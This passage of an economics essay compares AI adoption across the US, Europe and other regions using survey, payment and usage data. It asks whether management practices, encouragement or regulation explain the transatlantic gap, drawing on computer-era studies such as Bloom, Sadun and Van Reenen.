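The strongest evidence against an American lead comes from the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, which asks firms in the EU and the United States the same questions. EIB (2025) found that 37% of EU firms used generative AI, compared with 36% of US firms. In the EIB's overview of the same survey, use of advanced digital technologies in general was also similar, at 77% in the EU and 78% in the United States. The generative AI comparison avoids the mismatch between the Eurostat and Census questions, and it covers only the technology that Bick and colleagues asked workers about.

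The American sample is small, however. Ipsos, the polling company that ran the survey, reports 11,990 interviews in the EU and 801 in the United States in its summary, *EIB Investment Survey 2025*. At that size, chance alone could move the American figure by three points or more in either direction. A modest American lead is therefore possible, but one as large as 34% against 20% is unlikely.

The same survey shows a large difference in how widely firms apply AI once they have it. Among firms that use AI, 81% of American firms apply it in more than two activities, compared with 55% in the EU. European firms lag in customer service, internal processes, marketing and human resources. If these proportions also hold for generative AI, about 29% of American firms and 20% of European firms use it in more than two activities. This fits the worker survey, where the gap in hours is much larger than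 the gap in the share of users. It also resembles the computer era, when European firms in some industries bought nearly as much technology as American firms but did less with it.

Some European countries also use AI as much as America does, even though the European average is lower. Eurostat's 2025 figures, reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, put the share of businesses using AI for any purpose at 42% in Denmark, 37.8% in Finland and 35% in Sweden, all at or above the projected American rate. The lowest rates are in Romania (5.2%), Poland (8.4%) and Bulgaria (8.5%). Rich countries tend to have higher rates, with the Nordic and Benelux countries, Germany and Austria ahead of France and of southern and eastern Europe. The gap between Denmark and Romania is more than twice as large as the projected gap between the United States and the EU.

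Payment records don't rely on what people say in surveys. *Europe vs the US* (Rama, 2026) tracks purchases of 34 popular consumer AI tools using data from Stripe, which processes payments for most of the leading AI start-ups. British consumers were as likely as Americans to pay for one of these tools, while EU consumers were about 60% as likely. Rama considers this gap small because few people anywhere pay for AI, so the difference is only a few percentage points, and because about half of consumers on both sides of the Atlantic use AI in some form. But in relative terms, the gap in paying customers is larger than the one Bick and colleagues find among workers.

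Rama also finds that Europeans who pay for AI spend as much on it as Americans who pay, or slightly more, and takes this as a sign that they use it as intensively. Spending is a weak proxy for intensity because many consumer subscriptions cost the same however much the customer uses them. Bick and colleagues also note that ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus value added tax in Europe, which is more in dollars at recent exchange rates. Europeans who pay may also be unusually keen on AI, as Rama acknowledges. The consumer data do not show what happens inside firms, where the gap in hours emerged.

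### Other regions

No survey as comparable across countries as that of Bick and colleagues covers Asia, the Gulf or Africa, so comparisons with these regions rely mostly on AI companies' data on their own users. Microsoft uses anonymous data from its own products, adjusted for each country's access to devices and the internet, to estimate the share of working-age people who use generative AI for any purpose. *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, ranks the United Arab Emirates first at the end of 2025, at 64%, followed by Singapore at 61%. The United States ranks 24th, at 28%, behind France at 44%.

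Microsoft's figures for France and the United States conflict with the worker survey, in which Americans use AI more than the French both at work and at home. The survey is the better guide here because it asks people directly. Microsoft has to infer what people do on devices it cannot observe, and small errors in that adjustment can change a country's rank considerably. For the Emirates and Singapore, which lead by more than 30 points, ordinary errors would not change the conclusion that use is very widespread. Use can also rise quickly. South Korea climbed from 25th to 18th place in the second half of 2025, when its usage reached about 30%. Microsoft attributes the rise to government policy, new consumer features and better performance in Korean.

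Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes a different measure. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person. In the September 2025 *Economic Index* report, Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6 and the United States 3.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Across countries, 1% higher income per head was associated with about 0.7% more use per head. The index covers one product, which programmers use heavily and which Anthropic does not offer in China, so it reflects skilled office work more than AI use in general. Still, use per working-age person was about thirteen times as high in the United States as in India, a much larger gap than any between the United States and Europe.

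China is hard to compare with other regions because its people mostly use domestic products. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that tracks internet use, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 36% of the population. This figure includes use for leisure and schoolwork, so it is not comparable to the 43% figure for American workers. It does suggest that China is closer to the rich countries than to the poor ones. Microsoft estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North, meaning the rich countries, used AI at the end of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the rest of the world. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in half a year.

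### Gaps inside countries

The differences within a country are often larger than those between America and Europe. In the seven countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed, the share of workers using AI was on average 25 percentage points higher among university graduates than among other workers, and 14 points higher among people up to 45 than among older ones. Men were ahead of women by only 4 points, and in Germany they were not ahead. In every country, more than half of workers in computing and mathematical occupations used AI, compared with fewer than 27% of those in personal services.

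AI use also varies greatly with workplace size. In the United States, 53% of workers in establishments with more than 250 employees used AI, compared with 26% in establishments with fewer than ten. In the smallest establishments, Americans were about as likely to use AI as Europeans, but a gap appears in larger ones. Use rises more steeply with size in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden than in Germany, France and Italy. Whatever gives America its lead therefore seems to operate in organisations large enough to have managers.

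Official figures for firms show the same pattern. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the association of European chambers of commerce, finds that small and medium-sized firms lag behind large ones in AI use in every country it covers. In Latvia, 63% of large firms and 15% of small ones used AI in 2026, according to the national statistical office (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana*, 2026). A large Latvian firm is more likely to use AI than the average firm in Finland, which has one of the highest rates in Europe.

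Finnish industries differ almost as much. Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026), a release from the Finnish statistical office, puts AI use at 96% of firms in publishing, telecommunications and IT services, 79% in professional services and 71% in wholesale trade, but 36% in transport and 32% in construction. Only 27% of Finnish firms had written rules or guidance for using AI, about half the share that used it, so much of this adoption may still be informal. The Paper's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes an analysis by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published on 14 October 2026, that also found very fast growth and large differences between sectors.

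### Are the gaps widening?

European countries have moved further apart in their use of AI, measured in percentage points. The share of EU firms that used AI for any purpose was 8% in 2021 and about the same in 2023, then rose to 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Between 2021 and 2025, the standard deviation across European countries, a measure of how far a typical country lies from the average, rose from 4.9 to 10.0 points. The countries that led in 2021 mostly still led in 2025. Part of the rise in adoption from 2024 to 2025 may be an artefact, because Eurostat added image, video and sound generation to its list in 2025, and firms that used only these tools would have been counted as users for the first time.

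Yet countries moved slightly closer together in proportional terms, because average adoption grew faster than the spread. The standard deviation fell from about 60% of the average adoption rate in 2021 to about 50% in 2025. In 2026, the share of German firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 26% to 37%, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland, use rose by 17 points to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

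| Firms using AI for any purpose | 2025 | 2026 | Rise in points | 2026 as a multiple of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 38% | 55% | 17 | 1.5 |
| Germany | 26% | 37% | 11 | 1.4 |
| Latvia | 12% | 18.5% | 6 | 1.5 |

Finland pulled further ahead of Latvia in percentage points, while adoption in Finland, Germany and Latvia all grew by about half. Adoption of a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few non-users remain. If two countries follow the same curve a year or two apart, the gap in points widens while the leader is on the steep part and shrinks later, even though the lag in time stays the same. Germany in 2026 was almost exactly where Finland had been a year earlier, and Latvia was slightly below the EU average of 2025. On these figures, the laggards in northern Europe are a year or two behind, which is much less alarming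 than a gap of 18 or 36 points. It is less clear whether Romania or Bulgaria is on the same curve at all.

The transatlantic gap among workers also seems to have grown. Between mid-2025 and early 2026 the American rate rose by 3.6 points, more than the rate in any of the six European countries. The rise was between 0.1 and 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy, which had the lowest rates to begin with. With 3,000 to 5,000 respondents per country and round, the American rise is larger than chance would normally produce. But the differences between it and the rises in Germany, France and Italy are about the smallest that samples of this size can detect, and they cover only eight months.

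Firms' answers point to more similar growth. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the share of American firms using AI in production grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, before the survey question changed. On the new question, the share rose by roughly half, from 17% in November 2025 to about a quarter in December 2026. German firms' use grew by 42% between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. The American and German levels are not comparable, but any undercounting should affect both years of a survey alike. On these growth rates, American firms were not clearly pulling away from German ones.

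## Does management explain why American firms gain more from new technology?

American firms may have gained more from computers because of conditions in the United States, such as a large market, strong competition, light regulation and many graduates, or because of how their managers run them. These explanations are hard to separate using American data, because almost every firm in the data has both advantages. A better comparison is possible in Europe, where American companies own many shops, offices and factories that follow European law and serve European customers.

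### American firms in Europe

*Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) used these sites to test whether the American advantage comes from the firms themselves or from operating in the United States. If it comes from the firms, and multinationals take their methods abroad, American-owned sites in Britain should get more out of their computers than other sites there; otherwise, they should get no more. The fairest comparison is with sites owned by other multinationals, which are also large and used to working across borders.

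The study starts from a production function, an equation that links a firm's output to its inputs:

$$Q = A\,O^{\alpha_O}\,C^{\alpha_C+\sigma O}\,L^{\alpha_L-\sigma O}\,K^{\alpha_K}\,M^{\alpha_M}$$

Here $Q$ is output, $C$ is information technology (IT, which in this study essentially means computers), $L$ is labour, $K$ is other capital, $M$ is materials and $A$ is general efficiency. $O$ stands for organisation, meaning management practices that might suit computers. The exponent on an input is its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of it. The exponents are fixed numbers in a standard production function, but in this one the elasticity of IT is $\alpha_C+\sigma O$. If $\sigma$ is positive, the same computer adds more to output in a firm with a higher $O$. Labour's exponent falls by $\sigma O$, so $O$ does not change the firm's returns to scale.

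Taking logarithms and dividing by labour gives an equation that a regression can estimate:

$$\ln\frac{Q}{L} = \alpha_C\ln\frac{C}{L} + \sigma\left(O\times\ln\frac{C}{L}\right) + \alpha_K\ln\frac{K}{L} + \alpha_M\ln\frac{M}{L} + \dots$$

The interaction term is the product of $O$ and IT per worker, and its coefficient, $\sigma$, measures how strongly management and IT complement each other. Because the two are complements, firms with a higher $O$ should also buy more IT.

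Bloom and colleagues first tested the model on a panel of over 11,000 British establishments that Britain's statistical office surveyed between 1995 and 2003. The panel covers shops and business services as well as factories, but not finance. American companies owned about 8% of the establishments, other multinationals owned 31%, and purely domestic firms owned the rest. In 2001, IT capital per worker was 52% above the industry average in American-owned establishments and 20% above it in those owned by other multinationals.

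The British data don't cover management, so ownership stands in for $O$. The table shows roughly how much output per worker rose when IT capital per worker rose by 10%.

| Rise in output per worker for 10% more IT | Domestic firms | Other multinationals | American-owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT-intensive industries, comparing different establishments | 0.37% | 0.36% | 0.75% |
| Other industries, comparing different establishments | 0.46% | 0.52% | 0.58% |
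| IT-intensive industries, following the same establishments over time | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.49% |
| Other industries, following the same establishments over time | 0.16% | 0.17% | 0.10% |

Following the same establishments over time is the stricter test because it removes the effect of any permanent trait, such as a good location, that could make a site both productive and well equipped. In this test, American-owned establishments in IT-intensive industries gained about four times as much from extra IT as the others did, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. American ownership made no detectable difference in other industries. The IT-intensive industries include retail, wholesale and business services, where much of the transatlantic productivity gap opened after 1995.

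Bloom and colleagues tested several other explanations. Only the return on IT was different at American-owned sites in Britain, which counts against profit shifting. If multinationals had made their British sites look more productive by changing the prices their subsidiaries charged one another, the measured returns on materials and buildings should have been distorted too. Multinationals from outside Europe and the United States, such as Japanese ones, had no similar advantage. This counts against the idea that American firms did better because only the best of them expanded as far as Britain, while weaker European firms could manage the shorter distance.

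### What changed after a takeover

American companies might also buy British establishments that already use computers well. To check this, Bloom and colleagues looked at IT-intensive industries and compared the establishments that American firms bought during the period with those that other firms bought.

In the three years before a takeover, establishments that American firms later bought got no more from IT than other targets. Their estimated elasticity was 0.067 lower than that of establishments bought by domestic firms, a difference well within the margin of error. In the three years after the takeover, it was 0.054 higher. For establishments bought by other multinationals, the difference from those with domestic buyers was only 0.007. The American advantage appeared mainly after the first year, rising from a statistically insignificant 0.019 to 0.066 in the second and third years.

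Only 261 observations come from before the takeovers, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference between the targets of American and other buyers. The change from before to after is significant only at the 10% level. Still, if American firms had just picked better targets, the advantage should have been there from the start. Instead it took a year or more to appear, as one would expect if the new owners had to reorganise the work first.

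### Scoring how firms manage people

American-owned firms could differ from others in many ways besides management, so the second part of the study measured management directly. A team of 51 interviewers telephoned managers at about 4,000 firms in Europe, the United States and Asia in 2006. They asked open questions, such as how the firm promotes its employees, followed up until they had concrete examples, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The managers did not know they were being scored.

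Four of the eighteen questions covered people management, meaning how a firm hires, promotes and rewards staff and deals with poor performers. Bloom and colleagues expected these practices to matter most because computers change people's jobs. When American banks introduced cash machines and personal computers in the 1980s, they needed fewer tellers. Branch staff began to sell mortgages and insurance, which had been the branch manager's job, and regional managers could monitor branches remotely. A bank that could not move, retrain, promote or dismiss people would have gained little from the machines.

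American firms scored over half a standard deviation higher on people management than firms elsewhere. American subsidiaries in Europe also scored well above other multinationals' subsidiaries, so European law did not prevent them from managing people roughly as American firms do at home.

Bloom and colleagues then matched the scores to company accounts and computer counts for 720 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Sweden and Britain between 1999 and 2006. The elasticity of sales with respect to computers was 0.146 in a firm with an average people-management score. Each additional standard deviation in the score added 0.140, so the elasticity was about twice as large in a firm one standard deviation above average. These elasticities are larger than the British ones partly because most company accounts do not report materials.

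Before the regression included the management scores, American-owned firms had an IT elasticity 0.179 higher than domestic firms. With the scores included, the difference fell to 0.078 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. American firms apparently got more from computers largely because they managed people differently. Scores for shop-floor operations, targets and monitoring did not significantly affect the return to computers, so good management in general explains the result less well than people management does.

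The estimate is less certain when the regression follows the same firms over time. The coefficient on the interaction is then 0.128 and significant only at the 10% level. It drops to 0.099 when the return to computers can also vary with the share of graduates. That share may be part of the explanation, since firms with more graduates tend to manage people better.

Management also explains much less of the American lead in computer investment than of the lead in returns. American-owned firms had about 30% more computers per worker than comparable domestic firms, and still had about 24% more after the study controlled for people management. Bick and colleagues say the study found that management accounts for most of the American lead in both investment and returns. The results support this for returns, but management accounts for only about a sixth of the lead in investment.

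### How much of the computer-era gap?

Bloom and colleagues estimate that the higher American return to IT explains about half of the transatlantic gap in productivity growth after 1995. IT capital grew by about 22% a year relative to labour in both regions. In IT-intensive industries, American-owned establishments had an IT elasticity 0.037 higher than other establishments. If American firms had the same advantage at home, their productivity in these industries would have grown 0.037 × 22, or about 0.8 percentage points, a year faster than in Europe. These industries employ about half of all workers, so productivity across the whole economy would have grown about 0.4 points a year faster. The actual difference was at least 0.8 points.

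This estimate is very uncertain. The standard error on the 0.037 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.009 to 0.065, so the contribution could be anywhere from roughly a tenth to nine tenths of the gap. The calculation also assumes that a result for American multinationals in Britain applies to all American firms at home, including the many that never went abroad.

However, the result fits the industry accounts, in which TFP gains followed ICT use in the United States but not in Europe. High returns to ICT that were specific to American firms would produce that pattern.

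American management was already unusual before computers. In 1947 a productivity mission under the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe, called efficient management "the single most significant factor in the American productivity advantage". To explain why the gap opened only in the 1990s, Bloom and colleagues suggest that better management became more valuable when IT prices began to fall faster after 1995. In 2012 they predicted that American firms could pull ahead again if there were another wave of rapid technological change.

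### Police departments and Italian firms

Studies within a single country can test the same idea without the differences in law and markets that complicate transatlantic comparisons. *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Garicano and Heaton, 2010) followed American police departments from 1987 to 2003. More IT on its own was not associated with less crime or higher clearance rates, the share of crimes that the police solve. Departments with computers recorded more of the crimes that people reported, which made them look less productive. An earlier version of the study found that departments that adopted IT also became more complex to administer and employed more educated officers, but on average these changes did not come with more solved crimes.

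IT was associated with better results where police departments combined it with particular working practices, which Garicano describes in Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?*. Under CompStat, a system from New York, the police mapped crimes by computer, and precinct commanders had to answer for the figures in front of their colleagues. Clearance rates rose by 3.2 percentage points in departments that adopted IT with the full CompStat package but did not improve in those that bought the technology without it. The method came before the software. Jack Maple, the police lieutenant behind the system, had earlier tracked crimes in crayon on 55 feet of wall maps.

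Police chiefs chose whether to adopt CompStat, and a chief energetic enough to adopt it may also have improved policing in other ways. But the study shows that the same equipment can produce different results in organisations that do similar work in the same country.

Italy is a more extreme case of computers failing to raise productivity much. Between 1995 and 2015, output per hour grew by 6% there, compared with 28% in Germany and 40% in the United States. Using industry and firm data, Pellegrino and Zingales (2017) conclude in *Diagnosing the Italian Disease* that the most likely cause was that Italian firms could not take full advantage of ICT. They emphasize how firms choose and reward managers. Italian firms are unusually likely to promote people for loyalty and connections.

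Pellegrino and Zingales argue that it is rational for an individual Italian firm to choose managers for their loyalty. Italian banks lend partly on the basis of patronage, the legal system is inefficient, and tax evasion and bribery are common, so a loyal and well-connected manager may be worth more to the owner than an efficient one. The practice may have cost firms little until computers raised the value of efficient management. If this is right, Italian firms could not have solved their management problem by hiring better consultants.

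### What accounts for the AI gap?

The same question now arises for AI. A country with more graduates, software firms and large workplaces will use more AI even if its workers behave exactly like similar workers elsewhere. Bick and colleagues measured this effect with an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method that economists developed to study wage gaps. For each country they ran a regression of AI use on education, age, sex, occupation, industry and workplace size. They then split the gap between country $c$ and the United States in two:

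$$A_c - A_{US} = (X_c - X_{US})\,\beta_{US} + X_c\,(\beta_c - \beta_{US})$$

$A$ is the share of workers who use AI, $X$ is the make-up of the workforce (the share of graduates, of workers in large establishments and so on), and $\beta$ is the difference each characteristic makes to AI use. The first term, the composition effect, is how much the American rate would change if the United States had the other country's mix of workers and jobs. The second term is the gap that would remain if the mix were the same. Bick and colleagues print $X_{US}$ in the second term, but this seems to be a slip, because the two terms add up to the gap only with $X_c$. This does not affect the composition effect, which their formula and text both weight by American coefficients.

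How much of the gap in AI use is attributed to workplace size depends on which country's coefficients are used. In the United States, the rate of AI use is 27 percentage points higher in the largest establishments than in the smallest. Suppose that 10% of a European country's workers are in the smallest establishments but would be in the largest if the country had the American mix. At American rates, this difference in mix lowers the country's AI use by 0.10 × 27, or 2.7 points. If its largest establishments were only 15 points ahead of its smallest, the same difference would lower AI use by 1.5 points. AI use rises less steeply with size in Germany, France and Italy, so the American coefficients attribute more of the gap to workplace size than those countries' own coefficients would.

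Among employees, the gap in AI use between the United States and the six European countries averaged 10.9 percentage points. Differences in workforce composition account for 6.1 points of that gap, or 55%. Occupation, industry and workplace size make up two thirds of the composition effect, and age, education and sex make up the rest. Composition accounts for the entire gap in Sweden but none of it in Britain, where use would be even lower with the American mix of workers and jobs. Adam Blandin, one of the researchers, gave a lower estimate of between a third and a half in a Brookings interview, *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?* (2026).

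To explain the rest, Bick and colleagues asked workers whether their employer links rewards to performance, promotes based on performance rather than seniority, and acts when someone consistently performs poorly. They averaged the answers into an index of people management. Workers one standard deviation higher on the index were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI, and the United States had the highest average.

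The survey also asked whether employers encouraged workers to use AI, gave them AI tools and trained them. Employers with higher management scores did more of all three. Among workers who received neither tools nor training, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it, compared with 10% if it did not. Tools made a smaller difference, with 21% of workers who received only tools using AI. Training made no difference once the regression controlled for encouragement and tools.

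In the United States, 42% of employees reported receiving both encouragement and tools from their employers, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. About 70% of employees in France and Italy received no encouragement, tools or training, compared with 44% in the United States.

When Bick and colleagues added encouragement to the decomposition, composition and encouragement together explained more than 95% of the gap in five of the six European countries and 67% in Britain. Encouragement alone accounts for 80% of the average gap, which is nearly nine points. One of Sadun's slides gives the 80% as a share of the gap left after composition, but the paper and another slide give it as a share of the whole gap.

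If encouragement raises use by 37 points, and a European country has 24 fewer encouraged workers in every hundred than the United States, the difference in encouragement will lower its rate of use by 0.37 × 24, or about nine points. The shares of the gap explained by composition (55%) and encouragement (80%) add up to more than 100%, so the two overlap. Large firms and office-based industries probably encourage AI use more, so some of the effect attributed to occupation, industry and firm size in the first decomposition is attributed to encouragement in the second.

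### Does encouragement cause people to use AI?

This kind of decomposition shows which characteristics go together with use, and Bick and colleagues say their evidence is correlational. Brookings goes further in its summary of the paper, saying that management practices drove the major part of the gap, but there are several reasons to be more cautious.

The same workers report both whether they use AI and whether they are encouraged to, and someone who uses it every day is more likely to have noticed a manager's emails about it. Within each country, personal characteristics, occupation, industry and firm size together explain 16–19% of the variation in who uses AI. Adding a single question about encouragement raises this to 42–47%. An increase this large may mean that encouragement is very powerful, but the two questions may also partly measure the same thing.

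Encouragement can also be partly a result of use. Mert Demirer, who discussed the paper alongside Sadun, describes how a worker discovers a tool, tries it and shows it to colleagues, and only then does a manager notice and decide whether to approve or restrict it. Personal computers entered many offices this way in the early 1980s, when employees smuggled them in and claimed them on expenses as paperweights and office supplies. In a more recent survey that Demirer cites, 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work.

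Firms may also encourage workers to use AI because they expect it to help. A law firm that drafts contracts has more reason to promote chatbots than one that mostly appears in court, though both are in the same industry and employ the same occupations. The regressions control for occupation and industry only in broad categories, so some of this difference in usefulness would show up as an effect of encouragement.

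This possibility also affects how to read the results on management. Bick and colleagues find that the management index no longer predicts use once they control for encouragement, tools and training. They infer that performance pay does not lead workers to take up AI on their own and that firms raise use mainly by promoting and paying for it. But if performance pay did lead workers to try AI, and their managers then approved, controlling for that approval would make the effect of pay disappear from the regression, even though pay had started the process.

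The decomposition includes encouragement but not management, because the 2025 survey had no questions on how employers manage people, so it does not show that management explains 80% of the gap. A rough calculation gives a smaller figure. In the 2006 interviews, American firms scored a little over half a standard deviation higher than others on people management. If the workers' index differed by as much, and each standard deviation went with 9.6 points more AI use, management would account for about five points, somewhat less than half of the gap. Even this is probably too high, since well-managed firms also tend to have the kinds of workers who would use AI anyway.

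Evidence on firms is consistent with the workers' answers. In a survey by Britain's statistical office in late 2023, 2% of firms in the bottom tenth for management used AI, compared with 20% in the top tenth. The relationship was similar after allowing for firms' age, size, industry and region. Since the survey covers one country, differences in national regulation cannot explain the gap. But firms that adopt new management methods early may simply be keener to try new things, including AI.

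Comparisons between countries add little evidence. Management scores correlate at 0.81 with firms' use of AI for any purpose (eight countries) and at 0.83 with their use of it in production (nine countries). With only eight countries, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.25 to 0.96. The management scores date from 2013–14 and cover only manufacturing. Richer countries also tend to have both higher management scores and more AI use.

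Americans also use AI more in their private lives, where no employer encourages them. Encouragement at work could explain some of this gap, if people take home what they learn on the job. But the influence could also run the other way, as Demirer suggests that people who do not use AI at home may be less likely to use it at work. About 12% of Americans had not heard of generative AI, compared with about 15–23% of Europeans. Demirer does not think that attitudes explain the difference in use, because surveys find low trust in AI in both the United States and Europe.

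A company with offices in several countries could settle much of this by encouraging AI use in some randomly chosen teams and not in others. If encouragement works as the survey suggests, use should rise by about 37 points in the encouraged teams. If managers mostly encourage what their staff already do, the rise should be much smaller.

### A mistake or a sensible response?

Even if encouragement raises AI use, European employers may have good reasons to offer less of it. Sadun, who also co-wrote the 2012 study, asks whether the difference is an efficient response to labour market rules, regulation and the supply of skills, or the result of friction inside organisations. Such friction includes poor information about what AI can do, too little experimentation, and resistance from experts whose skills AI might devalue.

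Economists have long disagreed about whether some management practices raise output almost anywhere or the best practice depends on the firm's circumstances. *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2015) calls the first view "technology" and the second "design". Under the design view, promotion by seniority might weaken incentives in one industry but reduce office politics in another. A European firm that copied American practices would gain under the technology view, just as it would from a better machine, but could become less productive under the design view.

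Bloom and colleagues studied more than 10,000 firms in 30 countries and favoured the technology view, although they found some support for the design view. They estimate that management explains about a quarter of the differences in productivity between countries. The American subsidiaries in Europe also count against a pure design view. They faced the same laws and customers as local firms, but managed people differently and got more from their computers. Many European firms could presumably have done the same.

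Pellegrino and Zingales's account of Italy supports the opposite answer, since a firm there might lose loans or favours by promoting on merit. Institutions may also explain why American firms manage people differently. In their 2012 study, Bloom and colleagues point to stronger competition, more graduates, fewer firms that pass to the founder's eldest son, and lighter labour regulation. Across countries, a World Bank index of employment flexibility correlated at 0.71 with people-management scores. Dismissal rules could therefore affect AI use by shaping how firms manage people, as well as by making it costly to cut jobs.

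Indirect evidence suggests that AI being less useful in Europe does not fully explain its lower use there. Even in the European country where AI users report the smallest time savings, the share of working time they report saving is about a fifth smaller than the share American users report. If European conditions made AI much less useful, the gap should be larger. But people who already use AI probably have the most to gain from it, so this is weak evidence about colleagues whom European employers have not encouraged to use it.

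The answer matters for policy. Sadun suggests ways to reduce friction, such as subsidised AI licences for small firms, trials whose results a whole industry can share, and networks through which firms learn from one another. If European employers are already responding sensibly to their circumstances, these measures would achieve little, and the rules and institutions would have to change instead. Even if friction is the problem, it would not disappear quickly. Bloom and colleagues estimate that it costs a firm about twice as much to adjust its management as to adjust its buildings and machinery.

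## Does regulation explain Europe's slower uptake?

European employers may encourage AI less because the law makes it costly or risky to use. Hung Tran's *To bridge the transatlantic productivity divide, Europe needs structural reforms—and AI*, published by the Atlantic Council, lists burdensome regulations and fragmented markets first among the causes of Europe's slow growth, but tests neither. Regulation here includes rules with very different histories. Product market regulation, which limits entry, competition or conduct in markets for goods and services, is mostly national and was already in place when computers spread. The EU's laws on personal data and AI apply in every member state, and the earlier of them took effect only in 2018.

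### How rules can slow adoption

Much of the cost of complying with a rule does not depend on the size of the firm. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, requires many firms to appoint a data protection officer. The officer costs about the same whether the firm holds the records of ten thousand customers or a million. The cost per customer is therefore highest in small firms, and most European firms are small.

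Uncertainty about the rules can delay adoption even when adopting would be profitable on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system for sorting job applications costs a firm €100,000 to install. The system will earn €150,000 if the law turns out to be lenient and €60,000 if it turns out to be strict, and the firm thinks the two are equally likely. Installing now brings an average profit of €5,000. If the firm waits a year until the law is clear, it can choose to install only in the lenient case. Its average profit is then half of €50,000, or €25,000, less whatever it would have earned in the lost year.

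The firm can benefit from waiting because it could not get its €100,000 back. A chatbot subscription that it can cancel at any time carries little of this risk. Legal uncertainty should therefore discourage firms more from building AI into hiring, lending or production than from using chatbots to draft letters.

Weak competition gives firms less reason to adopt new technology, because a firm that no rival can undercut loses little by staying as it is. Protected industries also tend to charge other firms more for inputs such as electricity, phone lines and legal advice.

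Differences in national rules can keep firms small. A Portuguese company that makes payroll software has to rebuild its product for Spanish tax and employment law before selling it in Spain. Van Ark lists the barriers that stop innovative young firms from growing among the causes of Europe's widening productivity gap, and recommends completing the single market, in which goods, services, capital and workers are meant to move freely between EU members. Workers in large establishments use AI much more than workers in small ones, so anything that keeps firms small should also reduce AI use. This effect would appear as a difference in workplace size in the decomposition by Bick and colleagues, so regulation could cause some of the gap that they attribute to the mix of workers and jobs.

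Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that regulation of digital markets may also encourage firms to adopt AI by making clear who can use which data and on what terms.

### Product market rules and computers

In two studies from the early 2000s, economists argued that regulation had held Europe back. Giuseppe Nicoletti and Stefano Scarpetta (2003) used OECD indicators of how strictly countries regulate their markets and found some evidence that productivity grew faster where governments opened service industries to new firms. Christopher Gust and Jaime Marquez (2004), economists at the Federal Reserve, concluded that burdensome regulation, above all of labour practices, had slowed both productivity growth and the adoption of information technology in several industrial countries.

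Nicoletti and Scarpetta found that opening up services went with faster productivity growth in manufacturing but not in services themselves. This was puzzling because most of the transatlantic gap opened in services, so Inklaar and colleagues looked at services alone. They took their equation for the effect of computers on TFP growth and replaced ICT use with barriers to entry.

A country's average barriers across its service industries had no estimated effect on TFP growth (0.000, standard error 0.007). Barriers in the industry itself, which the OECD had measured for retail, transport, professional services, and post and telecommunications, were associated with slower TFP growth, as expected, but the estimate was not statistically significant. When the industries were taken separately, only post and telecommunications showed a clear effect (−0.041, standard error 0.012). The estimate for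 transport was −0.012, with a standard error of 0.008. During the 1990s, nearly every country moved post and telecommunications from a very restrictive regime to an almost fully open one, and TFP in the industry grew faster as the barriers fell.

The lack of a result in other services is only weak evidence that entry rules did not matter there. The retail indicators run from 1996 to 2003 and hardly changed in most countries, which makes an effect hard to detect. They may also miss the rules that matter most to shops, such as land zoning. The transport indicator averages very different rules for road, rail and air.

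The telecommunications result is firmer but explains little of the divergence. Europe almost kept pace with America in software and telecommunications after 1995, perhaps partly because governments had opened the market. The study's results for trade, finance and business services were inconclusive.

### Protected suppliers and the spread of AI

Nicoletti and Scarpetta's puzzle has a plausible answer. Manufacturers buy electricity, transport and legal advice, so rules that shelter those suppliers from competition raise costs in factories. Nicoletti, with Cette and Vernerey, has now tested whether such rules also slow AI. They use Eurostat's survey of firms, which gives the share using AI in 24 industries and 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025. For industry $i$ in country $c$ they calculate a regulatory burden:

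$$B_{ci} = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\,R_{cj}$$

Here $R_{cj}$ is how strictly country $c$ regulated the supplying industry $j$ in 2018, and $w_{ij}$ is what industry $i$ buys from industry $j$, as a share of its own output. For example, if an industry spends 10% of its output on energy, where the country's score is 3, and 5% on legal and accounting services, where the score is 2, its burden is 0.10 × 3 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.4. The spending shares come from American data so that European firms' reactions to their own regulation cannot distort them.

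Industries with a heavier regulatory burden used less AI, as did digitally intensive industries in countries with stricter regulation of digital markets. Like those of Inklaar and colleagues, the regressions control for country, industry and year, which rules out many rival explanations, such as a nation's general enthusiasm for technology. Because these controls remove each country's average, Cette and colleagues can compare heavily exposed industries with lightly exposed ones, but they cannot estimate how much regulation lowers a whole country's use of AI. Their survey also does not cover the United States.

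### What the data protection law did to computing

The best evidence on the effects of an EU-wide digital rule comes from the GDPR, because it has a clear starting date and researchers can compare the firms it affects with American firms that do no business in Europe.

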